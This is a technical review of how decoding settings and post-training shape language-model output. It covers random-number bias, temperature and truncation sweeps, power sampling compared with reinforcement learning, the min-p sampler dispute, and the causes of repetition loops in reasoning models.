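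Evidence from other models suggests that the effect is common but not universal. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a post-trained model chose 42 in 78 percent of 200 requests for a number from 1 to 100. When the prompt ruled out 42, the model's most frequent choice was 37, at 52 percent. Five other model families each had a favourite too. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested larger recent models. Kimi-k2.5 chose almost uniformly when asked in English for an integer from −10 to 10, but always gave the same answer when asked in Chinese. Qwen-3.6's choices of four-digit PINs were almost perfectly uniform in both languages. Results from a single prompt in a single language are therefore weak evidence of a model's general ability to choose at random.

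### Does post-training reshape the distribution or steer through it?

The narrowing has two possible explanations. Post-training might mainly change how responses begin, with the model then continuing in the same narrow range of ways as the base model would from that opening. Or it might change which continuations are likely even when the preceding text is the same. Yang and colleagues favour the first explanation, which they call a hypothesis.

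To test it, they had the base model Llama-3-70B write responses, with the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplying a single word whenever the base model's top token had a low probability. Most of these words came near the beginning of the response. The base model's branching factor then dropped quickly on general instructions and more slowly on MMLU. Short pieces of assistant-style text can therefore lead a base model into narrow continuations. The result shows that the base model can already produce these continuations, but it doesn't show that post-training only selects them.

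Token-by-token comparisons of the models on the same text give more support for steering. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning to solve reasoning problems. In responses to competition mathematics problems, the base and trained models' distributions were almost identical at more than 83 percent of positions for one training method and more than 98 percent for another.

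Supervised fine-tuning changes the distribution more. *The Imitation Game* (2026) generated text with post-trained models by greedy decoding and looked up how the base model ranked each token. When the post-trained model had undergone supervised fine-tuning on reasoning data, the base model ranked the generated token first at 78.9 percent of positions and below third at 5.5 percent. Many of the tokens whose rank changed concerned formatting and description rather than reasoning.

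We should expect high agreement, because most tokens in a response complete a word, phrase or formula that has already begun, and any two competent models will agree on them. In a 200-token response, the remaining 5.5 percent is 11 tokens, and changing a single forking token can change the answer.

Random numbers are a better test because the text before the answer leaves the choice open. Ansari started the post-trained models' replies with "Answer:" and gave the base models a format in which a number had to come next. The base models still spread their probability widely, while the post-trained models concentrated it on one or a few numbers, often not the base model's most likely one. Different opening words can't explain this, because each model had to supply the number first. Some other text might make a base model give 17 an equally high probability, but the experiment provides no evidence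 that the preference existed before post-training.

Post-training also did more than sharpen the existing distribution, since sharpening would have left the same number most likely. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) applies the same reasoning to predictions of human behaviour. Base models predicted that behaviour better than their post-trained versions did in almost every direct comparison. If the post-trained models had only become more deterministic, their top choices would match people's choices at least as often as before.

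The evidence fits a mixture of the two explanations. Post-training barely changes the distribution at most positions, and an assistant-style opening can account for some of the narrowing. But post-training can also add preferences at open choices that the base model did not show. The mixture probably depends on the training method, since the reinforcement learning in *Sparse but Critical* changed few positions, whereas fine-tuning in the Olmo 3 Think line removed most of the variety in meaning.

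The base model may be a less neutral reference than it once was. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a short essay, points out that so much text now comes from ChatGPT that models can pick up its narrow style without preference training of their own. If a recent base model learned some of these habits in pretraining, comparing it with its post-trained version would understate how much assistant training has narrowed the output.

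## What does changing the temperature or the truncation reveal?

A decoding setting changes which texts a model produces without changing the model, so a researcher can vary it in an experiment. If a behaviour appears at one setting but not at another, the comparison helps locate it in the model's distribution. It may lie on the most probable path, among the continuations that sampling usually produces, or in the tail of unlikely tokens.

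### The most probable text is not like human text

Holtzman and colleagues compared the main decoding methods in the 2019 paper that introduced top-p sampling. They had GPT-2 Large, a base model with 762 million parameters, continue the openings of web documents for up to 200 tokens. They generated 5,000 passages with each method and computed the passages' perplexity under the same model.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop | HUSE |
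|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% | – |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% | – |
| Beam search, 16 beams | 1.48 | 28.94% | – |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% | 0.79 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |

HUSE measures how hard it is to tell generated text from human text, given the model's probabilities and people's ratings of how typical the text seems, so a higher score is better. Top-p text came closest to human text in perplexity and had the highest HUSE, though top-k with a large k did nearly as well.

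Greedy decoding and beam search produced dull or repetitive text that had a far higher probability under the model than human writing does. Given a story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, beam search repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Pure sampling produced text that was too improbable, including a confused passage about "Bolivian Cavalleros".

Holtzman and colleagues suggest that human text is improbable because people avoid stating the obvious. But even a perfect model's most probable text would be unusual. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) illustrates this with a coin. If the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 20 flips is 20 heads. That sequence is about 160 times as probable as any particular sequence with 14 heads, but it comes up in only 0.08 percent of trials.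 The 38,760 sequences with 14 heads together come up in 19 percent of trials.

With pure sampling, by contrast, a perfect model's text would come from the same distribution as human text, so it would have the same average perplexity. The gap between 22.73 for pure sampling and 12.38 for human text is therefore evidence of an error in GPT-2's distribution. Holtzman and colleagues attribute the error to the tail, which they say has too much total probability.

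Larger base models still have this problem in open-ended writing. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) averaged the entropy at each step over 5,000 generated texts. This average rose as the texts went on, whereas the entropy of human text stays about level. On encyclopedia articles and stories, it rose about as fast in larger models as in smaller ones. Post-trained models have less of this problem because their distributions are more concentrated, which also makes their accuracy less sensitive to decoding settings. Holtzman and colleagues note that their warning against probable text applies to open-ended writing. When a task has a right answer, greedy decoding is often among the best settings.

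### How to read a temperature sweep

In a sweep, the researcher runs the same prompts at several temperatures and compares the results. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 requests at every temperature from 0 to 1. The refusals then don't depend on one particular sequence of tokens or on rare tokens. However, if the first token of each refusal has a probability of 99.9 percent, all these temperatures give nearly the same distribution, and the sweep tests very little. Checking the entropy, or how much the wording changed, shows whether the temperature changed the sampling enough that it could have affected the refusals.

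A result that appears only at temperature 0 may be a small preference that greedy decoding has exaggerated. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 55 percent on each of 100 questions, greedy decoding produces 100 yeses, while sampling at temperature 1 produces about 55. A long greedy response can also be very improbable as a whole. If its 200 tokens have a geometric mean probability of 97 percent, the full response has a probability of 0.2 percent. Such results, including the common case of repetition loops, matter to anyone who uses the model with greedy decoding, but they are poor evidence of what the model usually produces.

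If a behaviour appears only when the tail is sampled, the evidence is weaker still. The softmax gives every token some probability, so a high enough temperature can produce almost any text. A researcher can test whether the tail is responsible by repeating the run at the same temperature with truncation, and can use teacher forcing to compute the text's probability at temperature 1. A rare behaviour may still matter, because one that occurs once in a million responses will occur about a thousand times in a billion.

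The outcome of a sweep also depends on what the researcher measures. In *On Temperature-Constrained Non-Deterministic Machine Translation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 22 translation systems. At a temperature of 0.5, ten translations of the same sentence differed in wording but had almost the same meaning. At higher temperatures, the meaning changed too. Averages can also miss part of the effect. When the researchers ranked five of the systems using 10, 20 or 50 translations per sentence, the worst translation of each sentence largely determined the ranking.

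### Two sweeps with different results

Suau, Ferrando and colleagues (2026), in *The Communication Bottleneck*, tested how well models can put a nested calculation into words. One model turns an expression like (A + B) × C into a short word problem without mathematical symbols. A model then tries to recover the expression from the word problem alone, and a computer algebra program checks the result. The researchers ran Phi-4, a post-trained open-weight model, five times at each of 11 temperatures. Accuracy fell from 35.7 percent at temperature 0 to 30.7 percent at 0.4 and 13.9 percent at 1. The standard deviation between runs was below 1.5 points, so chance can't explain the drop.

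Part of the loss came from word problems that failed an automatic check, for example because they contained mathematical notation. The share that passed fell from 89.6 to 70.5 percent. Among those that passed, the success rate also fell, from about 40 to 20 percent, which accounts for roughly two-thirds of the total loss.

Accuracy fell most on expressions with five levels of nesting, from 34.6 to 12.7 percent, while accuracy on those with two levels stayed between 53 and 63 percent. The two-level result is rough because the test set has only 15 such expressions. A simple model explains why longer calculations are more fragile. If each operation is correct with probability q, all n operations in an expression are correct with probability qⁿ. Lowering q from 0.95 to 0.90 reduces the success rate from 90 to 81 percent for two operations, but from 66 to 43 percent for eight.

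*QuantEval* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the temperature had almost no effect on scores. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 on quantitative finance at temperatures of 0, 0.3 and 0.7, with top-p at 0.95. Accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points on knowledge questions and 0.8 on calculations. The largest change was 1.7 points, in the share of trading programs that ran without errors.

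The test had only 60 programming tasks, so each one counts for 1.7 percentage points. Three runs of Gemini at the same temperature, 0.7, scored 63.3, 60.0 and 65.0 percent, a wider spread than changing the temperature produced. The sweep rules out a collapse in programming performance, but it could easily have missed a loss of two or three points.

The two studies' different temperature ranges don't fully explain the contrast, since Phi-4 had already lost 5 points by temperature 0.4. The contrast could also come from the finance study's stronger models, its use of top-p to remove the tail, or its mostly short-answer questions. Rerunning Phi-4 on the word problems with top-p at 0.95 would at least show how much of its loss came from the tail.

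### Why text breaks down at high temperature

A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, and the text falls apart because each one becomes part of the context for everything that follows. Holtzman and colleagues describe this as the model confusing itself. After an invented word or a sudden change of subject, the text no longer resembles the training data, and the next distribution tends to be flatter and less reliable, which makes another odd token more likely. Without this feedback, a higher temperature would only add a few odd words to a sensible text.

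Even a small error rate matters over a long text. If sampling picks an unsuitable token 1 percent of the time, the chance of at least one in 200 tokens is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87 percent. In the extreme case, every token from the first unsuitable one onward is spoiled. If the chance of that first error is 0.1 percent per step, doubling the text from 100 tokens to 200 almost quadruples the expected number of spoiled tokens, from about 5 to 19.

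*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) found that this kind of error accumulation can grow nearly with the square of the length. Perplexity on human text hardly reflects it, because teacher forcing restores a correct context at every step. Perplexity correlated at 0.9997 with the average error per step, but only at 0.40 with the accumulated error per token.

The drift also occurs at temperature 1. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) found that entropy rose with length in text generated by GPT-2 and by an older type of network. In theory, even a small error per token can cause drift that grows with the square root of the number of tokens. A higher temperature starts the drift sooner, while a low temperature can make entropy collapse and the text repeat.

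Measurements on long outputs are harder to interpret at high temperature. If a model fails a mathematics problem at temperature 1.5, a temperature sweep doesn't show whether the model chose a wrong step or became incoherent after sampling a meaningless word. One way to separate the two is to cut the response just after the first very improbable token and continue it several times at a low temperature. If most continuations recover, that token did little harm by itself.

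### Sharpening tokens or sharpening sequences

Lowering the temperature favours the more probable tokens at each step, which does not always favour the more probable sequences. Suppose a response can start with A, which has a probability of 0.6, or B, which has 0.4. After A there are ten equally likely endings, so each complete response has a probability of 0.06. After B there is only one ending, so that response has a probability of 0.4 and is the most probable. Lowering the temperature makes it less likely, because A is favoured at the first step.

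Suppose a model starts its response with token A with probability 0.6 and with token B with probability 0.4. Ten equally likely responses start with A, and only one starts with B. At a temperature of 0.5, the sampler squares the first-token probabilities to get 0.36 and 0.16, then rescales them to sum to 1, so it picks A 69 percent of the time. Squaring the probabilities of complete responses instead gives 0.0036 for each response that starts with A, or 0.036 in total, and 0.16 for the one that starts with B. After rescaling, B has a probability of 82 percent.

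| Method | Starts with A | Starts with B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own distribution | 60% | 40% |
| Temperature 0.5 at each token | 69% | 31% |
| Squared sequence probabilities | 18% | 82% |

The second method samples from what researchers call the power distribution, which raises the probability of every complete sequence to a power α and rescales. With α = 1/T, the weight it gives to a token x can be written as

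weight(x) = p(x)^α · Σ p(ending | x)^α,

where the sum runs over all the ways the text could end. The first factor is the ordinary effect of temperature. The second is large when a few endings have most of the probability and small when many share it. It is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 for A and 1 for B, which reverses the order.

The two methods can differ because a network supplies only next-token distributions. A footnote in the essay *What does a language model model?* points out that the procedure that uses the network defines the distribution over whole texts, so changing the procedure changes that distribution.

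Favouring B does not always help. If the ten endings after A are ten ways to phrase the right answer, sharpening whole sequences penalises that answer for having many phrasings. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) avoids this by sharpening the distribution over final answers. In its tests, this method was more accurate than power sampling and took much less computation, although a simple majority vote among sampled answers did best on one set of mathematics problems.

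### Sampling from a sharpened base model

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) used the power distribution to study reinforcement learning. Some researchers think that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers mainly concentrates a base model's probability on solutions it could already produce. If so, sharpening the base model directly should give similar results without further training.

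No one can compute the power distribution exactly, because rescaling would require the probability of every possible text. Karan and Du used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two texts' probabilities. It repeats four steps:

1. Start with a partial response.
2. Choose a random position and generate a new continuation from there.
3. Compute how probable the new text is under the base model, relative to the old one.
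4. Keep the new text if it is sufficiently more probable, and otherwise keep it only with a certain chance.

With α = 4, if the unmodified base model generated the new continuations, the algorithm would accept a text half as probable as the current one with probability (1/2)³, or one in eight. The exponent is 3 rather than 4 because the base model already proposes probable texts more often. In practice, Karan and Du generated the proposals at a temperature of 0.25 and adjusted the acceptance rule accordingly. They extended the response in blocks of 192 tokens, with ten proposals per block, which took about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

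They compared this with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, applied to competition mathematics problems. The table shows the share of problems solved with a single response.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
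| Phi-3.5-mini, mathematics | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, programming | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, programming | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

Power sampling came within 4 points of GRPO on mathematics for both Qwen models and did better than GRPO on programming. But lowering the temperature alone closed more than half of the mathematics gap between the base models and GRPO. A study that compares a trained model with its base model at temperature 1 will therefore attribute to training some gains that a decoding setting can provide.

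The Phi-3.5-mini results are weaker evidence about base models, because that model had already been post-trained. The large lead over GRPO on programming is partly due to GRPO making the model worse.

Power sampling also kept more variety than GRPO. Karan and Du counted a problem as solved if any of several responses was right, and by this measure power sampling solved more mathematics problems than GRPO for every number of responses above one. GRPO's responses were concentrated among those the base model rated most probable, as the sharpening view predicts.

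### Does reinforcement learning do more than sharpen?

Sharpening can help only if the right answers are already the more probable ones. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) expresses this as a gap δ, the average log-probability of correct responses minus that of incorrect ones under the current power distribution. If P is the share of correct responses, the effect of raising α is

dP/dα = P(1 − P) · δ.

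Accuracy rises while δ is positive and falls when it is negative. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026), a method designed to follow the power distribution more closely gave the best results on the stronger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On the weaker Phi-3.5-mini, it scored 43.6 percent, while a cruder approximation scored 46.6 percent. Choosing the best of several ordinary samples often matched or beat power sampling.

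The gap between RL training and power sampling is larger on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME competition problems from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. On an easier set of problems, power sampling beat ordinary sampling at temperature 0.6 by 2 to 4 points for three base models. On AIME, power sampling gave no consistent gain and did not meaningfully beat greedy decoding.

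This doesn't prove that a sharpened base model would fail, because the algorithm may not have come close to the power distribution on such long responses. Under power sampling, the share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12.2 to 22.4 percent, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7 to 13.1 percent. Repetitive text is often highly probable, so the power distribution itself may also contribute to the problem.

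Zhang and colleagues then ran the base and trained models side by side on the same text. At the roughly 4 percent of positions where their top tokens differed, the decoder used the trained model's top token. Everywhere else it sampled from the base model.

| Decoding on the 120 AIME problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, with "Alright" as the first word | 13.2% |
| Base model's own top token wherever the models differ, after "Alright" | 14.7% |
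| Trained model's top token wherever the models differ | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

Most of the gain depends on a small number of choices. A temperature below 1 can't reproduce them, because it never changes which token ranks first. The third row confirms that sharpening the base model's distribution at these positions adds only 1.5 points. Sharpening the distribution over whole sequences can change which token ranks first, as B shows, so a better sampler might still recover more of the gain.

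Concentration explains a good part of the gain on easier problems, where a low temperature alone brings the base model much closer to the trained one. On hard problems, training also changed which steps the model preferred. Calling that a new ability is partly a matter of definition, since the base model generated 96 percent of the tokens in the combined responses. Training also had a drawback, since with 256 attempts per problem the trained model solved 61.4 percent of the problems, compared with 67.5 percent for the combined decoder.

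### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues reported that min-p sampling, which sets its threshold relative to the top token's probability, improves quality and diversity compared with top-p and other methods, especially at high temperatures. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the evidence and concluded that it doesn't support the claimed improvements.

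The first problem was in the human ratings. The original paper left out a third of the scores, those for text sampled with temperature alone. It also pooled the remaining scores into a single test, although one of the top-p settings was p = 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding. Schaeffer and colleagues instead made 12 separate comparisons at the settings meant to give high diversity. Min-p was significantly better in five of them, but in only one after correction for the number of tests.

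Min-p had the higher average score in all 12. The data are compatible with a small advantage, but not with the claim that min-p was consistently better. Nguyen and colleagues then ran a second study that applied temperature before truncation instead of after it, so the two studies tested different samplers. In the second study, min-p led mainly at settings where every method scored below its own best.

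The benchmark results show why the two sides could disagree about the same method. Nguyen and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Temperature | GSM8K, top-p | GSM8K, min-p | GPQA, top-p | GPQA, min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 36.1% | 35.2% | 29.0% | 29.2% |
| 1.0 | 27.7% | 30.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
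| 1.5 | 0.7% | 18.4% | 24.8% | 28.1% |
| 2.0 | 0.0% | 6.2% | 6.5% | 26.3% |
| 3.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 24.6% |

On GSM8K, min-p is clearly better than top-p at a temperature of 1.5, but top-p is slightly ahead at 0.7, the temperature a user who wants correct answers would choose. Nguyen and colleagues defend comparisons at a fixed temperature by arguing that users often pick one. This is reasonable for someone who needs a high temperature, but it doesn't show that min-p gives better results when each method can use its best settings.

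GPQA questions have four options, so guessing gives 25 percent accuracy. At temperature 3, the model still produces valid answers with min-p, while with top-p it usually doesn't. But the min-p answers are no better than guesses, so the nearly flat min-p column doesn't show that the model kept its knowledge of science, only that its output stayed readable.

Schaeffer and colleagues also compared the methods on GSM8K, using nine models in base and post-trained versions, 31 temperatures, and six truncation values for each method that truncates. To give the methods equal tuning, they compared each one's best score from the same number of settings. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from the others, but it did better on two models with a different prompt format.

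Equal tuning matters because trying more settings raises the best score even if the settings make no difference. If measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten equally good settings will on average score 1.5 points above their true level. In a separate test, where a language model judged creative writing, min-p received about twice as much tuning as top-p and ten times as much as temperature alone.

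Samplers set to the same temperature aren't necessarily equally random either. In the rainbow example at temperature 3, min-p keeps two tokens, and the effective number of choices is only 1.6, while top-p keeps many more tokens. If min-p's text is more coherent at that temperature, that may simply be because it is less random. To find out whether a sampler improves the trade-off between quality and diversity, researchers should tune all the samplers to the same measured diversity and then compare quality.

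## What do repetition loops say about a model?

A repetition loop is output in which the same span of text repeats verbatim, often until the response reaches its length limit. Holtzman and colleagues found that almost three-quarters of GPT-2 Large's passages ended in a loop with greedy decoding, and almost none did with pure sampling. This suggests that decoding settings contribute to loops, but they can't be the whole cause, because some models loop far more often than others with the same settings.

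A repetition loop can start for one reason and continue for another. A model might begin to repeat itself because it never learned what should come next, then continue because the sampler has removed every other token. These causes need different measurements. The probabilities just before the first repetition are evidence about why the loop started, and those after several repetitions are evidence about whether the text can still leave it.

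### Each repetition makes the next one more likely

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how repeating a sentence changes its probability. They trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles and used teacher forcing to feed it repeated sentences. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love", and kept adding copies, up to 100. They did this with 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens.

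After a single copy, more than 90 percent of the tokens had a higher probability than the first time. The probabilities kept rising as the copies accumulated, then levelled off. Xu and colleagues call this self-reinforcement. It occurred even when the sentence was a string of random tokens, but the probabilities rose faster and reached higher levels for sentences that were more probable to begin with. Greedy decoding tends to produce such sentences, which helps explain why it loops so often.

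Only about 0.02 percent of sentences in the training text immediately repeat, so the model did not simply imitate that text. The loops more likely come from copying, which is often useful because names and set phrases recur throughout a document. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, develop pairs of attention heads called induction heads. One head records which token came before each position. The other uses this record to find earlier occurrences of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed them. In a loop, the same token followed every recent occurrence, so the second head makes that token more likely again.

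Xu and colleagues also showed that training can weaken the effect. They fine-tuned the model on artificially repeated sentences, penalizing it whenever the probability did not fall from one copy to the next. The model then repeated itself much less, and its perplexity on ordinary text did not increase.

### Repetition in the training data

In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause of repetition in the training data. They measured repetition as the share of two-word sequences in a text that duplicate another one. They sorted each of five datasets by this measure, cut it into six parts with equal numbers of words, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. In every dataset, models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive text with greedy decoding. Their output was also more than ten times as repetitive as their training text.

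Repetitive documents may differ from others in many ways, so the correlation alone does not establish the cause. Li and colleagues also trained models on complete datasets while randomly hiding repeated phrases from the attention mechanism. This substantially reduced repetition in the output, which is better evidence that learning from repeated phrases contributes to loops.

The same measure helps explain why loops became rarer in chat models. In greedy output from the base model Llama 2 7B, 48 percent of two-word sequences were duplicates. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses with 5.5 percent duplicates, lowered this to 15 percent. Fine-tuning on instructions built from Wikipedia text, with 10.3 percent duplicates, raised it to 54 percent, so the instruction format alone was not enough to prevent repetition. Repetition also persisted in larger models. In one family,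 it fell sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters and then more slowly, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a lot.

Training data can't be the only factor, though. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) compares 17 models in a simple test. The test starts from two random tokens and repeatedly adds the model's most probable next token given only the last two. The result is the share of 96 starts that end in one token repeating forever. Pythia-160M and RWKV-4-169M are about the same size and were trained on the same collection of text, the Pile. They reached a line break about equally often, from 43 and 47 percent of starts. Pythia then repeated the line break forever, while RWKV always moved on to other tokens.

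Something other than data and size must explain that difference, such as the architecture, the tokenizer or the training schedule. However, the test is far from normal use. In four of six models, the self-repeating endpoints disappeared when the context was 16 tokens instead of two. Vera Zúñiga also points out that a comparison of finished models can't refute an experiment that changed the training data.

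### The same output from different mechanisms

Loops that look alike can also depend on different processes inside one model. *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) compared two ways of getting the base model Pythia-1.4B to repeat itself. Some prompts were ordinary passages, and 82.5 percent of them led to a loop. The others already contained a repeated sequence, which made copying the obvious way to continue, and all of them led to a loop.

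With the ordinary passages, the repeated tokens had high probabilities from the early cycles, and many attention heads were active, focusing on tokens that carry little information. With the copying prompts, the probabilities started low and rose sharply around the second cycle, and the repetition depended on a small group of heads that had specialised during training. Under top-p sampling, the copying loops continued with nearly the same text as under greedy decoding when the prompt contained several copies of the span, while the wording of the natural loops varied more.

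Mahaut and Franzon hypothesize that models fall back on natural repetition when they can't retrieve relevant information from the context. The differences between the two kinds of loop were small in the smallest model. They also tended to fade in later cycles, so by the time a researcher notices a long loop, its probabilities may no longer show how it began.

### Reasoning models and errors in learning

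Loops became a serious problem again with reasoning models, and many developers advise against running these models at low temperatures. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested nine open-weight reasoning models on the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions. They generated 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of about 30,000 tokens and no repetition penalty. They counted a response as looping if any 30-token span occurred at least 20 times.

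| Model | Responses with a loop at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, teacher of the OpenThinker3 models | 4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

All nine models looped at temperature 0, and the loops became less common as the temperature rose. Within a family, smaller models looped more. At temperature 0, only small numerical differences can make the 20 responses to a problem diverge, so the responses are far from independent and these percentages depend mostly on 60 problems. But the same patterns appeared on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, in the two model families tested on it.

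The strict definition of a loop also affects the measured rate. A threshold of 10 tokens occurring 10 times would raise the rate for QwQ-32B from 4 percent to 49 percent. The researchers read the additional responses and found that nearly all were false alarms, such as a derivation that reused a long formula.

The most informative comparison is between the OpenThinker3 models and their teacher, QwQ-32B. The OpenThinker3 models are distilled, meaning that they learned from responses the teacher wrote. A student that had learned its teacher's distribution perfectly would loop as often as the teacher. The 1.5-billion-parameter student looped in 30 percent of responses and the teacher in 4 percent, so the student's distribution must differ from the teacher's in ways that produce loops. Pipis and colleagues call such differences errors in learning.

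The models also looped more often on harder problems. The researchers ranked the problems by each model's accuracy at temperature 0.8. At temperature 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51 percent of its responses to the 20 hardest problems and 13 percent of those to the 20 easiest. This fits the explanation, since a model should have more errors in its distribution where it has learned less.

The two Phi-4 models were the exception and looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then endlessly repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text", and they found the answer more often when the problem was easy. A loop therefore doesn't always mean that the problem was too hard for the model.

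### A hard step next to an easy one

An error in learning could produce a loop as follows. Suppose a solution has reached a point where the teacher takes the right next step with probability 0.7 and restates an earlier fact with probability 0.3. There are five possible next steps. The student has learned that one of them should come next, but it has not learned to use the details of the problem that determine which one is right.

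Training rewards the student for giving high probability to what the teacher wrote. If each of the five steps is right equally often and the student can't distinguish the cases, it does best by dividing the 0.7 equally among them. Each step then gets 0.7/5 = 0.14, while restating the fact is easy to learn and keeps its 0.3. Greedy decoding therefore restates the fact, even though the five steps that make progress have a total probability of 0.7. This returns the solution to the same point, where greedy decoding restates the fact again.

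In general, if the easy action has probability p and there are n indistinguishable steps, each step gets (1 − p)/n. The easy action is the most probable one whenever n is greater than (1 − p)/p. For p = 0.3 this threshold is 2.33, so three indistinguishable steps are enough.

The effect of temperature follows from the same numbers.

| Temperature | Student restates the fact | Student takes the right step | Perfect learner takes the right step |
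|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% | 84% |
| 1 | 30% | 14% | 70% |

At temperature 1, the chance of ten restatements in a row is about 6 in a million, so the loop has practically disappeared. But the student still takes the right step only one time in seven. If every other choice eventually leads back to the same point, the student will need about seven attempts on average, compared with 1.4 for a perfect learner. Raising the temperature further hardly helps, because it makes the six actions more equally likely and can't raise the right step's probability above one in six. Sampling at a higher temperature removes the loop because the student no longer always takes the most probable action, but the student still doesn't know which step is right.

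Pipis and colleagues tested this with a small Transformer trained on an artificial task. In a network of points, a path leads from a start to a junction, where it splits into five branches, one of which leads to a goal. The training examples were walks in which each step moved toward the goal with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3. Returning to the start is easy to learn, but choosing the right branch is hard because it requires working out from a list of connections where each branch leads.

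With greedy decoding, the model often went back and forth between the start and the junction, and it reached the goal in only 5.5 percent of tests, compared with the 20 percent expected from choosing a branch at random. Higher temperatures greatly reduced the looping but raised accuracy only to about 20 percent. The training walks had never explored a wrong branch, so the model tended to return to whichever branch it had already tried.

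Adding such exploration to the training walks raised accuracy at temperature 1 to 72 percent, but the model's walks were still 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's. On a network with shorter branches, where the model could learn the right choice, it almost never looped at any temperature.

Evidence from a real response can't be as exact. The student model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, tried to solve an AIME problem about sorting twelve letters into two-letter words, and kept restating that the letters in each word are in alphabetical order. The researchers cut the response just before the final loop and had the student and its teacher each continue it five times with greedy decoding. All five of the student's continuations looped, and none of the teacher's did.

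They then sampled 50 continuations from each model and had GPT-5 check them for an idea that would advance the solution. Such an idea appeared in 1 of the student's continuations and 34 of the teacher's at temperature 0.7, and in 8 and 32 at temperature 1. The higher temperature helped the student, but it remained far behind the teacher. This is the pattern expected from the artificial task, though it comes from a single problem.

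Pipis and colleagues call the mechanism risk aversion, though it involves no judgement of risk. The easy action ranks first only because several alternatives share the probability of progress.

### The same small error every time

A loop can also start when nothing is hard to learn. Suppose the five branches are equally likely in the training walks, and a walk that reaches a wrong end returns to the start and tries again. A trained model will not learn probabilities of exactly 20 percent, and might give one branch 22 percent and another 18. If these errors varied randomly between visits, greedy decoding would try different branches and soon find the goal.

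In the experiment, the errors persisted. The same branch ranked first at 80 percent of consecutive visits to the junction. Part of this could be a reaction to the model's own earlier choice, but the second-ranked branch, which greedy decoding never takes, also stayed the same 60 percent of the time. The most-visited branch in each walk was visited 11.8 times on average, and only 44 percent of walks reached the goal.

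At the positive temperatures tested, the average fell to about 2.1 visits and accuracy rose to about 99 percent. Walks at temperature 1 were about as long as those of a perfect learner. Temperature worked well here because the learned probabilities were nearly right and greedy decoding had exaggerated tiny differences between them. Changing the training walks to make branches already tried slightly less likely also eliminated the greedy loops.

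One of OpenThinker3-1.5B's responses shows a similar pattern. While counting eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, the model made a mistake that led to a contradiction. It started again several times, making the same mistake and reaching the same contradiction each time. Unlike a model that only restates a fact, it made progress on each attempt, but it always followed the same faulty reasoning.

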